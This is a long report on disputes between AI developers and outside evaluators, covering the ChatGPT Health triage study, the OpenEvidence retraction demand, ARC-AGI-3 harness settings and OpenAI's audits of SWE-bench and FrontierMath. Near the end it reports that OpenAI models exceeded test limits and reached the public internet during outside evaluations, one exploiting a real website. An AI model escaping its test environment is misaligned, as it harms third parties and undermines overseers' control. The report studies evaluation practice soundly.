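The Mount Sinai team had released its vignettes and the chatbot's responses, so outsiders could test OpenAI's objection. A group led from Macquarie University in Sydney did so in two studies, which produced opposing results (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*).

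The first study tested five models on 17 new scenarios, which AI models had written under a physician's direction. Accuracy was 63.6% with the exam-style prompt and 70.1% with messages written the way a patient might write them. In one asthma case, requiring a letter as the answer hid the correct judgement of three models. When the models could answer in their own words, all five recommended emergency care in 25 of 25 attempts. When they had to give a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the right one 4 times out of 25, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. The other two, both Claude models, chose the right letter every time.

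An early version of the preprint contained only this study, under a title that blamed evaluation format and "not model capability". Kucharski cited the preprint as making a similar argument to OpenAI's. But the researchers then ran a second, stricter study on the original 60 vignettes, with six models, and withdrew the general claim that natural conversation rescues triage. This time they kept the medical facts the same and changed only the wording of the question, the form of the answer, or both:

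| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | One letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original prompt | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's own style | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The models missed more emergencies when they could answer freely, which OpenAI had said would be fairer. They missed about as many as ChatGPT Health had in the original study.

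Scoring is part of the reason. For the ketoacidosis case without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. Two AI judges had to reduce that advice to a single letter. Their instructions were to score the main recommendation and ignore the "if", so they often chose C, which meant seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. Every free-text miss on the emergency vignettes was a C. When the same models got the same message and had to answer with a letter, they chose the emergency department in all 12 runs.

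A four-letter scale can't record an answer like "today, and sooner if this reading is high". In 60% of the free-text answers, the urgency depended on something the model didn't yet know, and in 37% the model asked the patient at least one direct question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues regard such answers as the first turn of a conversation that their own test cut short. They propose a better experiment, in which researchers write the patient's replies in advance, let the model ask its questions, and score only the final advice.

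This preprint is the best evidence on the dispute, but it has major limitations. The group didn't test ChatGPT Health because the product wasn't available in Australia. They instead tested six models from three companies through a programming interface, without whatever instructions and safeguards OpenAI adds to its health product. The Mount Sinai team's study log lists the model behind ChatGPT Health as a version of GPT-5 mini, which wasn't one of the six.

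They also ran only one of the 16 variants of each vignette. Their 16.7% for the four emergencies should therefore be compared with ChatGPT Health's result on those same four prompts, which was one miss in four, rather than with 51.6%. One physician checked the rewritten messages, and the group counted questions and conditional advice by keyword search. Since each format produced a new answer, they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. They acknowledge this and don't claim that format alone explains the failures.

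### What remains of the ChatGPT Health finding

The answer key is open to some doubt. Of the 33 misses, 28 came from the asthma vignettes, and the physician who audited the preprint's results disagreed that the patient had to go to the emergency department at once. The patient could still speak in full sentences after using an inhaler four times. One physician's opinion doesn't outweigh those of three who worked from published guidelines, but it means some of the "errors" may be disagreements among doctors.

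All the models did poorly on the version of the asthma case without measurements. With the original prompt, the six other models chose the emergency department in only 4 of 12 runs, and they did no better in any other format. Current models may share a weakness, or the vignette may leave out information a doctor would need.

The version with measurements is worse for OpenAI. Given the original prompt, which forced them to answer with a letter, all six other models chose the emergency department in all 12 runs. ChatGPT Health, given the same prompt, recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, and it under-triaged 13 of the 16 variants. The format therefore can't fully explain the mistake. A weaker underlying model is one possible cause, and OpenAI could have checked this more easily than anyone.

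The crisis banner results also stand. Nobody had to convert prose into a letter to record whether a banner appeared. OpenAI's objection might still apply in part, since users rarely send test results along with suicidal thoughts, but neither the re-run as Kucharski quotes it nor the preprint tested the banner.

A version of the main claim that would survive the dispute is much narrower than the headlines:

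In January 2026, researchers gave ChatGPT Health two versions of an asthma case that three physicians considered an emergency. Each test was a single message that required a one-letter answer. In 28 of 32 tests, the product recommended something less urgent than going to the emergency room.

That is a specific and worrying result about one product. It doesn't support the claim that AI misses half of all emergencies, and OpenAI was right to resist that reading. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* reports that OpenAI has since announced a space in ChatGPT for sharing medical records. Running the same cases on the current product, with scripted patients and published transcripts, would now be more useful than further argument about the January version.

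### OpenEvidence and the comparison it lost

OpenEvidence, which isn't a frontier developer, sells doctors a tool that answers clinical questions from the medical literature. The company estimates that 40% of US physicians use the tool. On 12 June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York academic medical centre. They compared OpenEvidence and a similar product, UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did better on all three tests, according to Spichak's news article *Generalist Versus Specialist* in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*.

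Two of the tests were existing benchmarks. MedQA consists of questions in the style of medical licensing exams, and HealthBench, which OpenAI created, scores written answers against detailed rubrics. The researchers used 500 benchmark questions and had a panel of three AI models assess the answers. For the third test, they wrote 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three doctors from a pool of twelve judged each response for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which system had produced it.

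The third test exists because the referees didn't trust the other two. The general models' training data may have included the benchmark questions and their answers. A referee also considered the process circular, because the same institutions shape the benchmarks, the scoring rules and the models. OpenAI, for instance, had designed a test used to evaluate its own GPT-5.2.

OpenEvidence made the same criticisms in public, more heatedly. It wrote on LinkedIn that other models had already seen the benchmark questions and that HealthBench rewards style, citing an example in which its tool scored 20% lower because it hadn't used a particular email header. It also said the researchers had added the physicians' questions only after the referees objected. Kucharski confirmed the last point from the published reviews, but he couldn't judge the claims that relied on private data.

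These are reasonable doubts about two of the three tests. But contamination explains why OpenEvidence lost only if its own system had not seen the same questions, or had gained less from them. OpenEvidence had itself relied on this kind of test when it announced in the summer of 2025 that its AI was the first to score 100% on the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Kucharski asks whether the exam would have been dismissed as unrealistic if the tool had done badly.

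The last complaint weakens the company's case. Referees found a weakness, and the researchers responded by running a better test. They apparently also updated the models they tested, since they first submitted the paper on 1 December 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 came out the following February. After the long delays described in the previous section, this looks like peer review working well.

Two outside experts whom Spichak interviewed, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT and Adam Rodman of the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, found the physicians' questions the most convincing part of the study. Ghassemi also cautioned that general models write more fluently, and that doctors who rank whole answers may reward fluency along with accuracy. OpenEvidence could have raised this point in its defence. UpToDate's complaint that the sample was small and that nobody could reproduce the study was also more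 useful than most of what OpenEvidence wrote. The researchers had indeed released their scoring guide and some sample questions but not the full set.

OpenEvidence's most serious charge was about the researchers' motive. It said that they had asked for programming access to its system to power an in-house medical AI that would compete with OpenEvidence, that it had refused, and that "this paper coincidentally appeared" afterwards. It called this a massive undisclosed conflict of interest and wrote to *Nature Medicine*'s editors demanding a retraction and a public apology. Its cofounder Daniel Nadler told Spichak that academics had lost their posts for "far lesser cases of academic malpractice and naked intellectual dishonesty".

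Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests as its institution and the journal required. He declined to say more. Spichak's article, published on 31 July, does not mention a decision by the journal.

### Whether the paper met the grounds for retraction

COPE's grounds for retraction include clear evidence that the findings are unreliable, plagiarism, unethical research, manipulated peer review, and the authors' failure to disclose a major competing interest. For that last ground, the editor must judge that the interest would have unduly affected how they or the referees interpreted the work.

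OpenEvidence's criticisms of method are not clear evidence that the findings are unreliable. Even if an editor accepted all of them and set aside both benchmarks, the physicians' test would still favour the general models. Contamination from public benchmarks can't explain that result, because the researchers wrote new questions for the test. The remaining doubts are about fluency and about a sample of 100 questions that outsiders can't inspect in full. These are reasons to state the conclusion more modestly, and a suitable response would be a published letter or a request that the journal let a neutral group examine the questions.

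The conflict of interest is a better argument, because a journal can act on it even when the data are sound. A team building its own medical AI has a reason to want OpenEvidence to lose, and readers should know about it. But COPE's ground applies only if the competing project existed, the authors failed to disclose it, and it was important enough to have skewed the paper. OpenEvidence asserted the first two, and Oermann disputed the second. The journal could find out by asking both sides for their correspondence.

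If the company refused access after 1 December 2025, when the researchers had already submitted the paper, resentment can't explain why they began the study. If it refused earlier, the charge is more plausible, though still unproved. The doctors who judged the third test didn't know which system had written each answer, so the researchers' interests could hardly have affected those ratings, but they could have affected which questions the team chose and how it described the results. If the researchers did fail to disclose such an interest and the findings still held up, the usual remedy would be to correct the disclosure statement.

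Based on the published facts, the demand for retraction was not justified, but a request for an inquiry into the conflict of interest would have been fair. COPE's guidelines don't provide for an apology to the complainant.

OpenEvidence could also answer with data, and in a later preprint its tool outperformed the general models. None of the preprint's authors work for the company, but OpenEvidence helped develop and carry out the data collection and paid physicians to judge the answers in blinded surveys. The preprint disclosed all this, so readers can decide how much to discount the result. Each side can now cite blinded doctors who preferred the systems it favours. A third team using questions that neither side chose could do more to resolve the disagreement than a retraction.

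### The two responses side by side

| | OpenAI and ChatGPT Health | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|
| What the study claimed | The product under-triaged 52% of emergencies | General models beat specialist tools on three tests |
| The company's best point | The failures came from two scenarios, in a format without follow-up questions | Models may have seen the benchmark questions, and one benchmark rewards style |
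| Whether referees had raised it | Yes | Yes, at least on the benchmarks' independence and contamination |
| What the company said about the researchers | That it welcomed independent research | That they had hidden a conflict of interest and behaved dishonestly |
| Evidence it offered | A re-run, described in a post | Examples of scoring and contamination; later, involvement in a rival study |
| What it asked for | That readers interpret the result differently | Retraction and a public apology |
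| Independent check | A preprint that partly supports the company and partly undercuts it | None of the same comparison |

OpenAI tried to persuade readers and OpenEvidence tried to persuade an editor. Both left the decision to someone else, so neither policed research in the sense used here. But their approaches put very different pressure on the researchers who did the studies. A researcher who reads OpenAI's post learns that the next study should allow follow-up questions, while one who reads Nadler's remark about academics losing their positions may decide to test another company's product. OpenEvidence could fairly have reported a hidden conflict of interest to the journal privately and waited for the answer.

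The responses also depended on how much the researchers had published. Ramaswamy and colleagues had published every vignette, so OpenAI could run them again and the Macquarie group could criticise both sides. The NYU team withheld most of its physicians' questions. This can be justified, because published questions end up in training data, but it left OpenEvidence and UpToDate with little to examine in the most important part of the study.

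OpenAI's tone was better, but it also asked readers to take its claim on trust. It published only a percentage, although it had the model, the researchers' data and the money to run any version of the test. An outside group with none of that access released its prompts, the models' full answers, the judges' scores and its analysis code.

### A reply that Anthropic did not write

Readers can also mistake an outsider's rebuttal for a developer's. In June 2025 Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested models that reason before they answer, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On puzzles of increasing size, the models' accuracy collapsed to zero beyond a certain point. Within days a reply appeared, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Its first listed author was "C. Opus" of Anthropic, meaning the company's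 model Claude Opus, and some news reports credited the reply to Anthropic. The human author was Alex Lawsen of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who later said he had meant it as a joke and that it contained mistakes.

One of its objections was plainly right. The Apple team had marked models as failing when they didn't solve river-crossing puzzles that have no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Removing the impossible puzzles corrects the scoring, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve.

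A second objection, that the models didn't have room to write out their solutions, was right only for the largest puzzles. Moving a stack of *n* disks between pegs in the Tower of Hanoi takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so fifteen disks need 32,767. The models were limited to about 64,000 tokens (word fragments), or fewer than two per move, so they couldn't have written out a full solution even if they could solve the puzzle. But ten disks need only 1,023 moves, which would fit easily, and accuracy had already collapsed by about that size.

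Lawsen's reply also reported that models could solve the fifteen-disk puzzle by writing a short program to generate the moves. That is a good reason to avoid concluding that they didn't understand the puzzle. It doesn't refute the Apple result, which was about carrying out a long procedure step by step. A model can know a procedure without being able to follow it for a thousand moves.

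## When a developer disputes the test itself

The river-crossing error was easy to settle, because anyone can check that six pairs of people can't get across. Most complaints about a test are harder to judge. The fault may lie in the software that runs the model or in an answer key that outsiders can't see, and the developer making the complaint is also competing on the test. In 2026 OpenAI challenged how the nonprofit ARC Prize had tested one of OpenAI's models on puzzle games, and withdrew its support from two coding benchmarks that much of the industry was using.

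### Two settings on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is ARC Prize's benchmark of turn-based games played on a grid. The games come without instructions, so a model has to experiment, work out the rules and the goal, and remember what it learns. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's official harness. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the figure "scandalous". The score puzzled OpenAI because the same model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, published on 29 July 2026, traced much of the low score to two features of the harness.

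GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before each action, and the harness deleted that reasoning afterwards. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again every turn. OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning, using a setting called *retained reasoning*. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI replaced this with *compaction*, which summarises a long history so the model can continue from the summary.

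Neither setting would matter much on a multiple-choice exam, where the model answers each question once. But in ARC-AGI-3, a model may learn on its fifth move what a lever does and need that knowledge a hundred moves later.

On the benchmark's public games, the official harness gave a score of 13.3%. With both settings on, OpenAI reported 38.3% and one-sixth as many output tokens. The two settings roughly tripled the score, as OpenAI's title says. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester had scored 48%. The official score of 7.8% comes from the Semi-Private set, which ARC Prize doesn't publish, so comparing it with 38.3% makes the gain look fivefold when it was about threefold on the same games.

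The choice of games also matters because a model may have learned the public ones in training. ARC Prize considers the public games harder and expects models to do better on the hidden ones, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5 points higher on the public games. ARC Prize tolerates a difference of up to 15 points, so this gap doesn't show that the model had learned the public games. It is still a good reason to prefer hidden games, and ARC Prize recognises only scores on its hidden set as verified.

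### What ARC Prize accepted and refused

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted the main point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he said testers may use general-purpose settings if nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can switch them on. He acknowledged that models from different companies might then run under different conditions, which he found acceptable if the settings and costs were clearly reported. The Decoder read this as conceding that the official test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

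Chollet refused to allow harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. ARC Prize had evidence for this rule from a test with Duke University, which The Decoder described in an earlier article. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness's author had solved part of the first game for the model.

ARC Prize also defended its standardised set-up as the fair way to compare companies, but that defence depends on the set-up being neutral. According to The Decoder, the main disagreement was over whether ARC Prize had reached OpenAI's model through an older type of interface, without features that Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, the two companies' models were tested under different conditions despite using the same harness.

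OpenAI's reply was much better than the one it gave on ChatGPT Health. OpenAI kept the model, games and scoring the same and changed only the disputed settings. ARC Prize helped by publishing its testing code and replays of the games. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had examined 160 replays and reasoning traces, and OpenAI credits that analysis with prompting it to look more closely.

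### What 62.7% and 99.9% measure

In September ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, using both set-ups and hidden games, so readers no longer had to rely on OpenAI's own run. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the set-ups the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction.

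| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Hidden | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's, with both settings on | Public | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Standard | Hidden | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Hidden | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Hidden | 99.9% |

The 62.7% figure shows how Astra compares with other models when all get the same bare interface and must choose what to write down. The 99.9% figure shows how well Astra plays with the memory features OpenAI designed for it. A company choosing a model to run on OpenAI's service should care more about the second figure, because it can use those features too.

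The fair way to measure progress from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra is to compare 7.8% with 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes this point and admits that TNW's own launch coverage had compared 7.8% with 99.9%, which changes both the harness and the model. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% also changes both. TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

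Astra's results also qualify OpenAI's July complaint. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which no model could do if the harness were simply broken. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote unusually precise notes, in a shorthand it made up for each game, recording where objects were and which actions to take next. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score was therefore partly due to its own failure to keep good notes. OpenAI was still right that its customers wouldn't normally encounter that weakness, because its products keep the model's reasoning.

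The harness made more difference than the reasoning setting. With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points more than on the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. All six Provider Adapter runs fell between 96.7% and 99.9%, so it hardly matters that the headline figure is the best of them. The Standard scores are less regular, with 35.2% at no reasoning and only 17.5% at the low setting. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so chance may explain some of this, and small differences between models on that harness deserve little weight.

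Test owners also need scrutiny. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI labs, though its policy requires it to disclose them. The policy also gives donors no say over tests and bars staff with an interest in a lab from decisions about that lab. It caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but each of the twelve Astra runs cost more than $17,000.

ARC Prize didn't adopt OpenAI's broader conclusion either. TNW reports that OpenAI announced an era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the basis of the 99.9% score, in a launch post whose figures OpenAI later edited. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world mostly doesn't. It did change how it tested the model, as OpenAI had asked, and now publishes both scores with the harness named beside each.

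### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI has also examined the questions in other people's benchmarks. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, gives a model a report of a real bug in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model must write a fix that passes all of a set of tests it can't see. OpenAI thought many of these problems were unfair, so in 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three reviewers for each. It kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified.

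OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that OpenAI's own selection of problems was also faulty. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

Most of these tests were too strict. One checked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the bug report, so a working fix that used another name failed. Others tested for things nobody had asked for. In one case the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, but the benchmark described only one of them and tested all three.

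The Decoder wrongly reported the finding as "at least 59.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks". That figure is the share of the 138 audited problems that were flawed. Those 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum because the audit left out the other 362. The flawed share of those 362 is probably much lower, since OpenAI chose the 138 because a good model kept failing them, and broken tests can cause such failures.

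An auditor who examines only the tasks that models failed can find tests that reject correct work, but will miss many tests that accept bad work, which mostly show up among the tasks that models passed. The auditor will therefore tend to conclude that models are better than their scores.

OpenAI did look for contamination, which causes errors in the other direction. It had become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the bug report didn't clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's private reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized about each problem, using varied prompts over up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem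 for some tasks.

The two faults together make high scores hard to interpret. If models could pass the 82 flawed problems only by recalling memorized solutions, the highest possible score without memorization would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9%. A model at that level might have solved nearly every fair problem, or it might have failed many of them and passed flawed ones from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

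### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks for two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and searched the code for clues a programmer could have used, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 were found to be broken, or 34.1%.

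This audit found that some tests rejected good fixes, as before, and some instructions were incomplete or misleading. It also found that some tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

Models can pass at least some of the tasks the engineers called broken. The best model's pass rate of 80.3% is about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right about 249 broken tasks, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. With the lower count of 200, it must have passed at least 56. Weak tests could account for many of these passes, and memory or lucky guesses for others. The engineers may also have called some tasks broken that a good programmer could work out. Simply adding 30 points to a model's score to allow for the broken tasks would therefore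 be a mistake.

The method may have overcounted broken tasks. The engineers reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged, and after forming their own opinions, they could consult the filter's analysis. Mixing in some tasks that the filter had passed, without telling the engineers which ones, would have shown how often they found fault with those too. But the method may also have missed broken tasks among the 445 that the filter passed, because the engineers never saw them.

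### What outsiders could check

For both audits, OpenAI published totals, a description of its method and some examples. The February examples include test code and extracts from the models' answers. Neither post mentions a released list of the tasks OpenAI judged broken, with the reviewers' reasons. Outsiders can repeat the audit because the tasks are public, but without such a list they can't see where their judgement differs from OpenAI's or rescore other companies' models on the remaining tasks.

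Outside evidence of SWE-bench Pro's problems is partial. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already removed the benchmark from its rankings because some models had copied the fixes from the projects' commit histories, the logs of past code changes. That fault is different from the ones OpenAI counted, and it makes models look better. One outsider who reviewed every task judged 15–24% unsolvable, a lower range than OpenAI's, though it covers only unclear problems and overly narrow tests. The outsider also reported the problem on the benchmark's public code page and got no reply.

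OpenAI chose the problems in SWE-bench Verified itself, so when it criticised the benchmark it could not blame a slow or stubborn owner. Its record as a judge of coding benchmarks is mixed. It certified 500 problems in 2024 and found in 2026 that at least 82 of them were flawed. It then endorsed a replacement and rejected it within five months. OpenAI announced both reversals itself, which is more than most benchmark owners do.

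### When the owner makes the correction

Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the capability index described earlier, found even more errors in its own FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems developed with funding from OpenAI. When the benchmark was released, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. On 11 May 2026, it reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI said it believed most of the flags were correct and would publish new scores once people had checked the flags.

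A month later, Epoch AI released a second version. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records 135 corrected problems and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. The first version is still available, so readers can tell which set an old score came from.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that model scores generally rose after the benchmark was corrected, while the rankings stayed similar. The errors had therefore made AI look worse at mathematics without giving any company much of an advantage. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the corrected version, with 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems, so it is hard to argue that Epoch revised the benchmark to please OpenAI.

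Epoch replaced the faulty problems, rescored the models and gave everyone one official version to use, which OpenAI can't do for a benchmark it doesn't own. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes an earlier, smaller correction, in which Epoch found two faulty problems while evaluating GPT-5.2 Pro and corrected the scores of five OpenAI entries. But Epoch had also been wrong by a factor of six about its benchmark's error rate, and outsiders have to trust most of the repairs because only twelve problems are public.

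### A method that doesn't start from one company's failures

Academics at Stanford have tried to find faulty questions without reading all of them. The method in Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, starts from a table showing which models got which questions right. It assumes that a model's total score sums up its ability. From this they derive the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing:

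P(correct) = σ(θ − z)

Here θ is the model's ability, z is the question's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The chance of a right answer rises with ability on every question, so across many models, success on one question should never be correlated with failure on another. If strong models tend to miss a question that weak ones get right, the question may be flawed.

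One example is a word problem about popsicles and ice cream from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. The automatic grader accepted the answer "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although the prices in the question were given to the cent. In a Thai exam, text-recognition software had misread the numeral seven as a three, which removed the correct answer from the options.

Truong and colleagues applied the method to nine benchmarks and had reviewers check the 50 most suspicious questions in each. On the benchmark where the method performed best, 42 of the 50 (84%) were faulty. The university's publicity again overstated the findings. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) gives 84% as the result across all nine benchmarks. It also says that as many as one in twenty *benchmarks* are invalid, but the paper's figure of about 5% refers to the questions in GSM8K.

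Correcting that 5% changed the ranking. In an earlier revision of GSM8K that Truong and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second. A rival developer that checked only the questions its own model got wrong might never have found those errors, and would have had little reason to correct them.

The Stanford method can wrongly flag a sound question if it tests a different skill from the rest. It is also little use on a new benchmark that is still too hard for every model, because a question that every model fails can't be correlated with anything. Truong and colleagues recommend using results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organisations, which few new tests have. They released their code and data, so anyone can check the flagged questions. One of the senior researchers, Sanmi Koyejo, acknowledges funding from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among others, so even this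 work isn't entirely independent of the companies whose models are tested.

Finding the errors doesn't guarantee that benchmark makers will fix them. Koyejo told Stanford HAI that the makers' reactions had been "mixed", and that most agreed that tests need to be reliable but were often reluctant to commit to continuous improvement.

### How far to trust a contestant's audit

A developer has advantages in finding a test's faults. OpenAI could run o3 on the same problems 64 times and pay six engineers to read each failure, which an academic group would struggle to afford. OpenAI could also examine GPT-5.2's private reasoning, which academic groups usually can't do, and that is how it found the model was remembering the release notes. A developer also knows how its products normally handle a model's memory, so it will notice when a test harness handles it differently.

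The developer's conflict of interest affects which benchmarks it audits more than what it finds on any particular task. Outsiders can see when a test demands a function name that the instructions never mention, but they can't see which benchmarks the company chose not to audit because it was winning on them. The Decoder also points to a possible strategic motive for retiring SWE-bench Verified, since contamination can make rivals' models, especially open-source ones, look better.

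OpenAI's conduct is some evidence against the cynical reading. It published proof that its own model had memorised answers to one benchmark, and it reported that weak tests were inflating scores on another, SWE-bench Pro. But scores on both had reached about 80% by the time OpenAI rejected them, when a company gains less from another point or two. The audits would deserve more trust if OpenAI had examined a random sample of the tasks its models passed as well as those they failed, and had committed to the sample before seeing whose scores would change.

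How strong the evidence needs to be should also depend on what the company asks for. OpenAI's list of faults is a good reason for a benchmark's owner to recheck particular tasks, which the owner can do whatever OpenAI's motives are. Asking the whole industry to abandon a benchmark requires stronger evidence, because rivals lose a public comparison and have only OpenAI's totals to justify it. If OpenAI released the labels for all 286 flagged SWE-bench Pro tasks, the owner could repair the benchmark and rivals could contest each verdict.

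## Control through access, contracts and internal review

The disputes described so far began after publication, but a developer can also act earlier. It decides how long outsiders can use a model, writes the terms they accept before testing it, and reviews what its own researchers want to publish. It needs some of these powers to protect customers' data and public safety, but they can also give it control over the findings.

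### When the tested model is gone

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* recounts a 2023 comparison of the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a simple task, deciding whether a number is prime. Performance differed by up to 60% between versions, and many readers took this as proof that the models were getting worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University then tried composite numbers, which the original test had left out, and found that the models had mostly changed which answer they guessed. They could do this because OpenAI still offered both versions. It has since withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5, so outsiders could no longer settle a similar argument about them.

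Besides dealing with changing versions, testers can't tell which part of a chatbot caused a failure, because it combines a language model with hidden instructions, filters and search tools. Many tests also need the probabilities of words the model didn't choose, but companies release little beyond the text of an answer. For example, the most reliable way to find out whether a model can write grammatically is to compare the probabilities it gives to a correct sentence and to a slightly altered, incorrect one. Asking the model which sentence is correct is a different test, and it may favour larger and more heavily trained models.

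These obstacles don't affect all findings equally. One transcript can show that a model is capable of something, good or bad, and that finding still holds after the model is gone. A failure rate or ranking predicts future behavior only if the model stays the same. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* therefore accepts closed models as existence proofs but considers them adequate for measuring or comparing performance "only in principle". A developer's best demonstration is thus more likely to remain valid after the model is gone than a critic's measured failure rate, though the developer's own benchmark scores have the same weakness.

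Companies could fix much of this by letting researchers choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period, and giving some assurance that a version hasn't changed. According to the March 2026 paper, no company is known to do all of this. The paper also suggests that companies offer the language model without the surrounding software. In the meantime, it advises researchers to use open-weight models where they can, and says referees may reject a paper that uses a closed model without addressing the risks.

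If journals follow the advice to referees and turn away studies of closed models, which most people use, the makers of those models will face less outside scrutiny. The paper makes an exception for research on how deployed products affect people or cause harm. But the Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health both measured a closed model and studied possible harm, so a referee could have applied either the advice or the exception.

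Developers retire models largely because running them costs money. Anthropic gave that reason in November 2025, when it promised to preserve, for as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it has publicly released. Preserved weights don't help outsiders who can't use them, but a company could use them to reopen an old snapshot for a few weeks when someone disputes a published result about it. That would cost less than keeping the model available continuously.

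Security is another reason to control access. In August OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had gone beyond the limits of the test and reached the public internet during evaluations by two outside partners. In one case a model exploited a real website because the tester had misconfigured the test environment. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests and how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. OpenAI has good reason to do this, but the review also gives it more say over the tests most likely to produce alarming results. If it later refuses a test on security grounds, comparing that test with equally risky ones it allowed would help show whether security was the real reason.

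### Terms of use and the DeWitt clause

Anyone who tests a closed model through an ordinary account has accepted the company's terms of use. OpenAI's 2024 terms, for example, barred users from bypassing its safety measures, which researchers have to do to find out whether the measures work. OpenAI could suspend anyone who broke the terms. But its 2022 publication policy welcomed papers about its models and made advance notice optional, so a researcher planning a test that bypassed safety measures had to guess which document OpenAI would apply.

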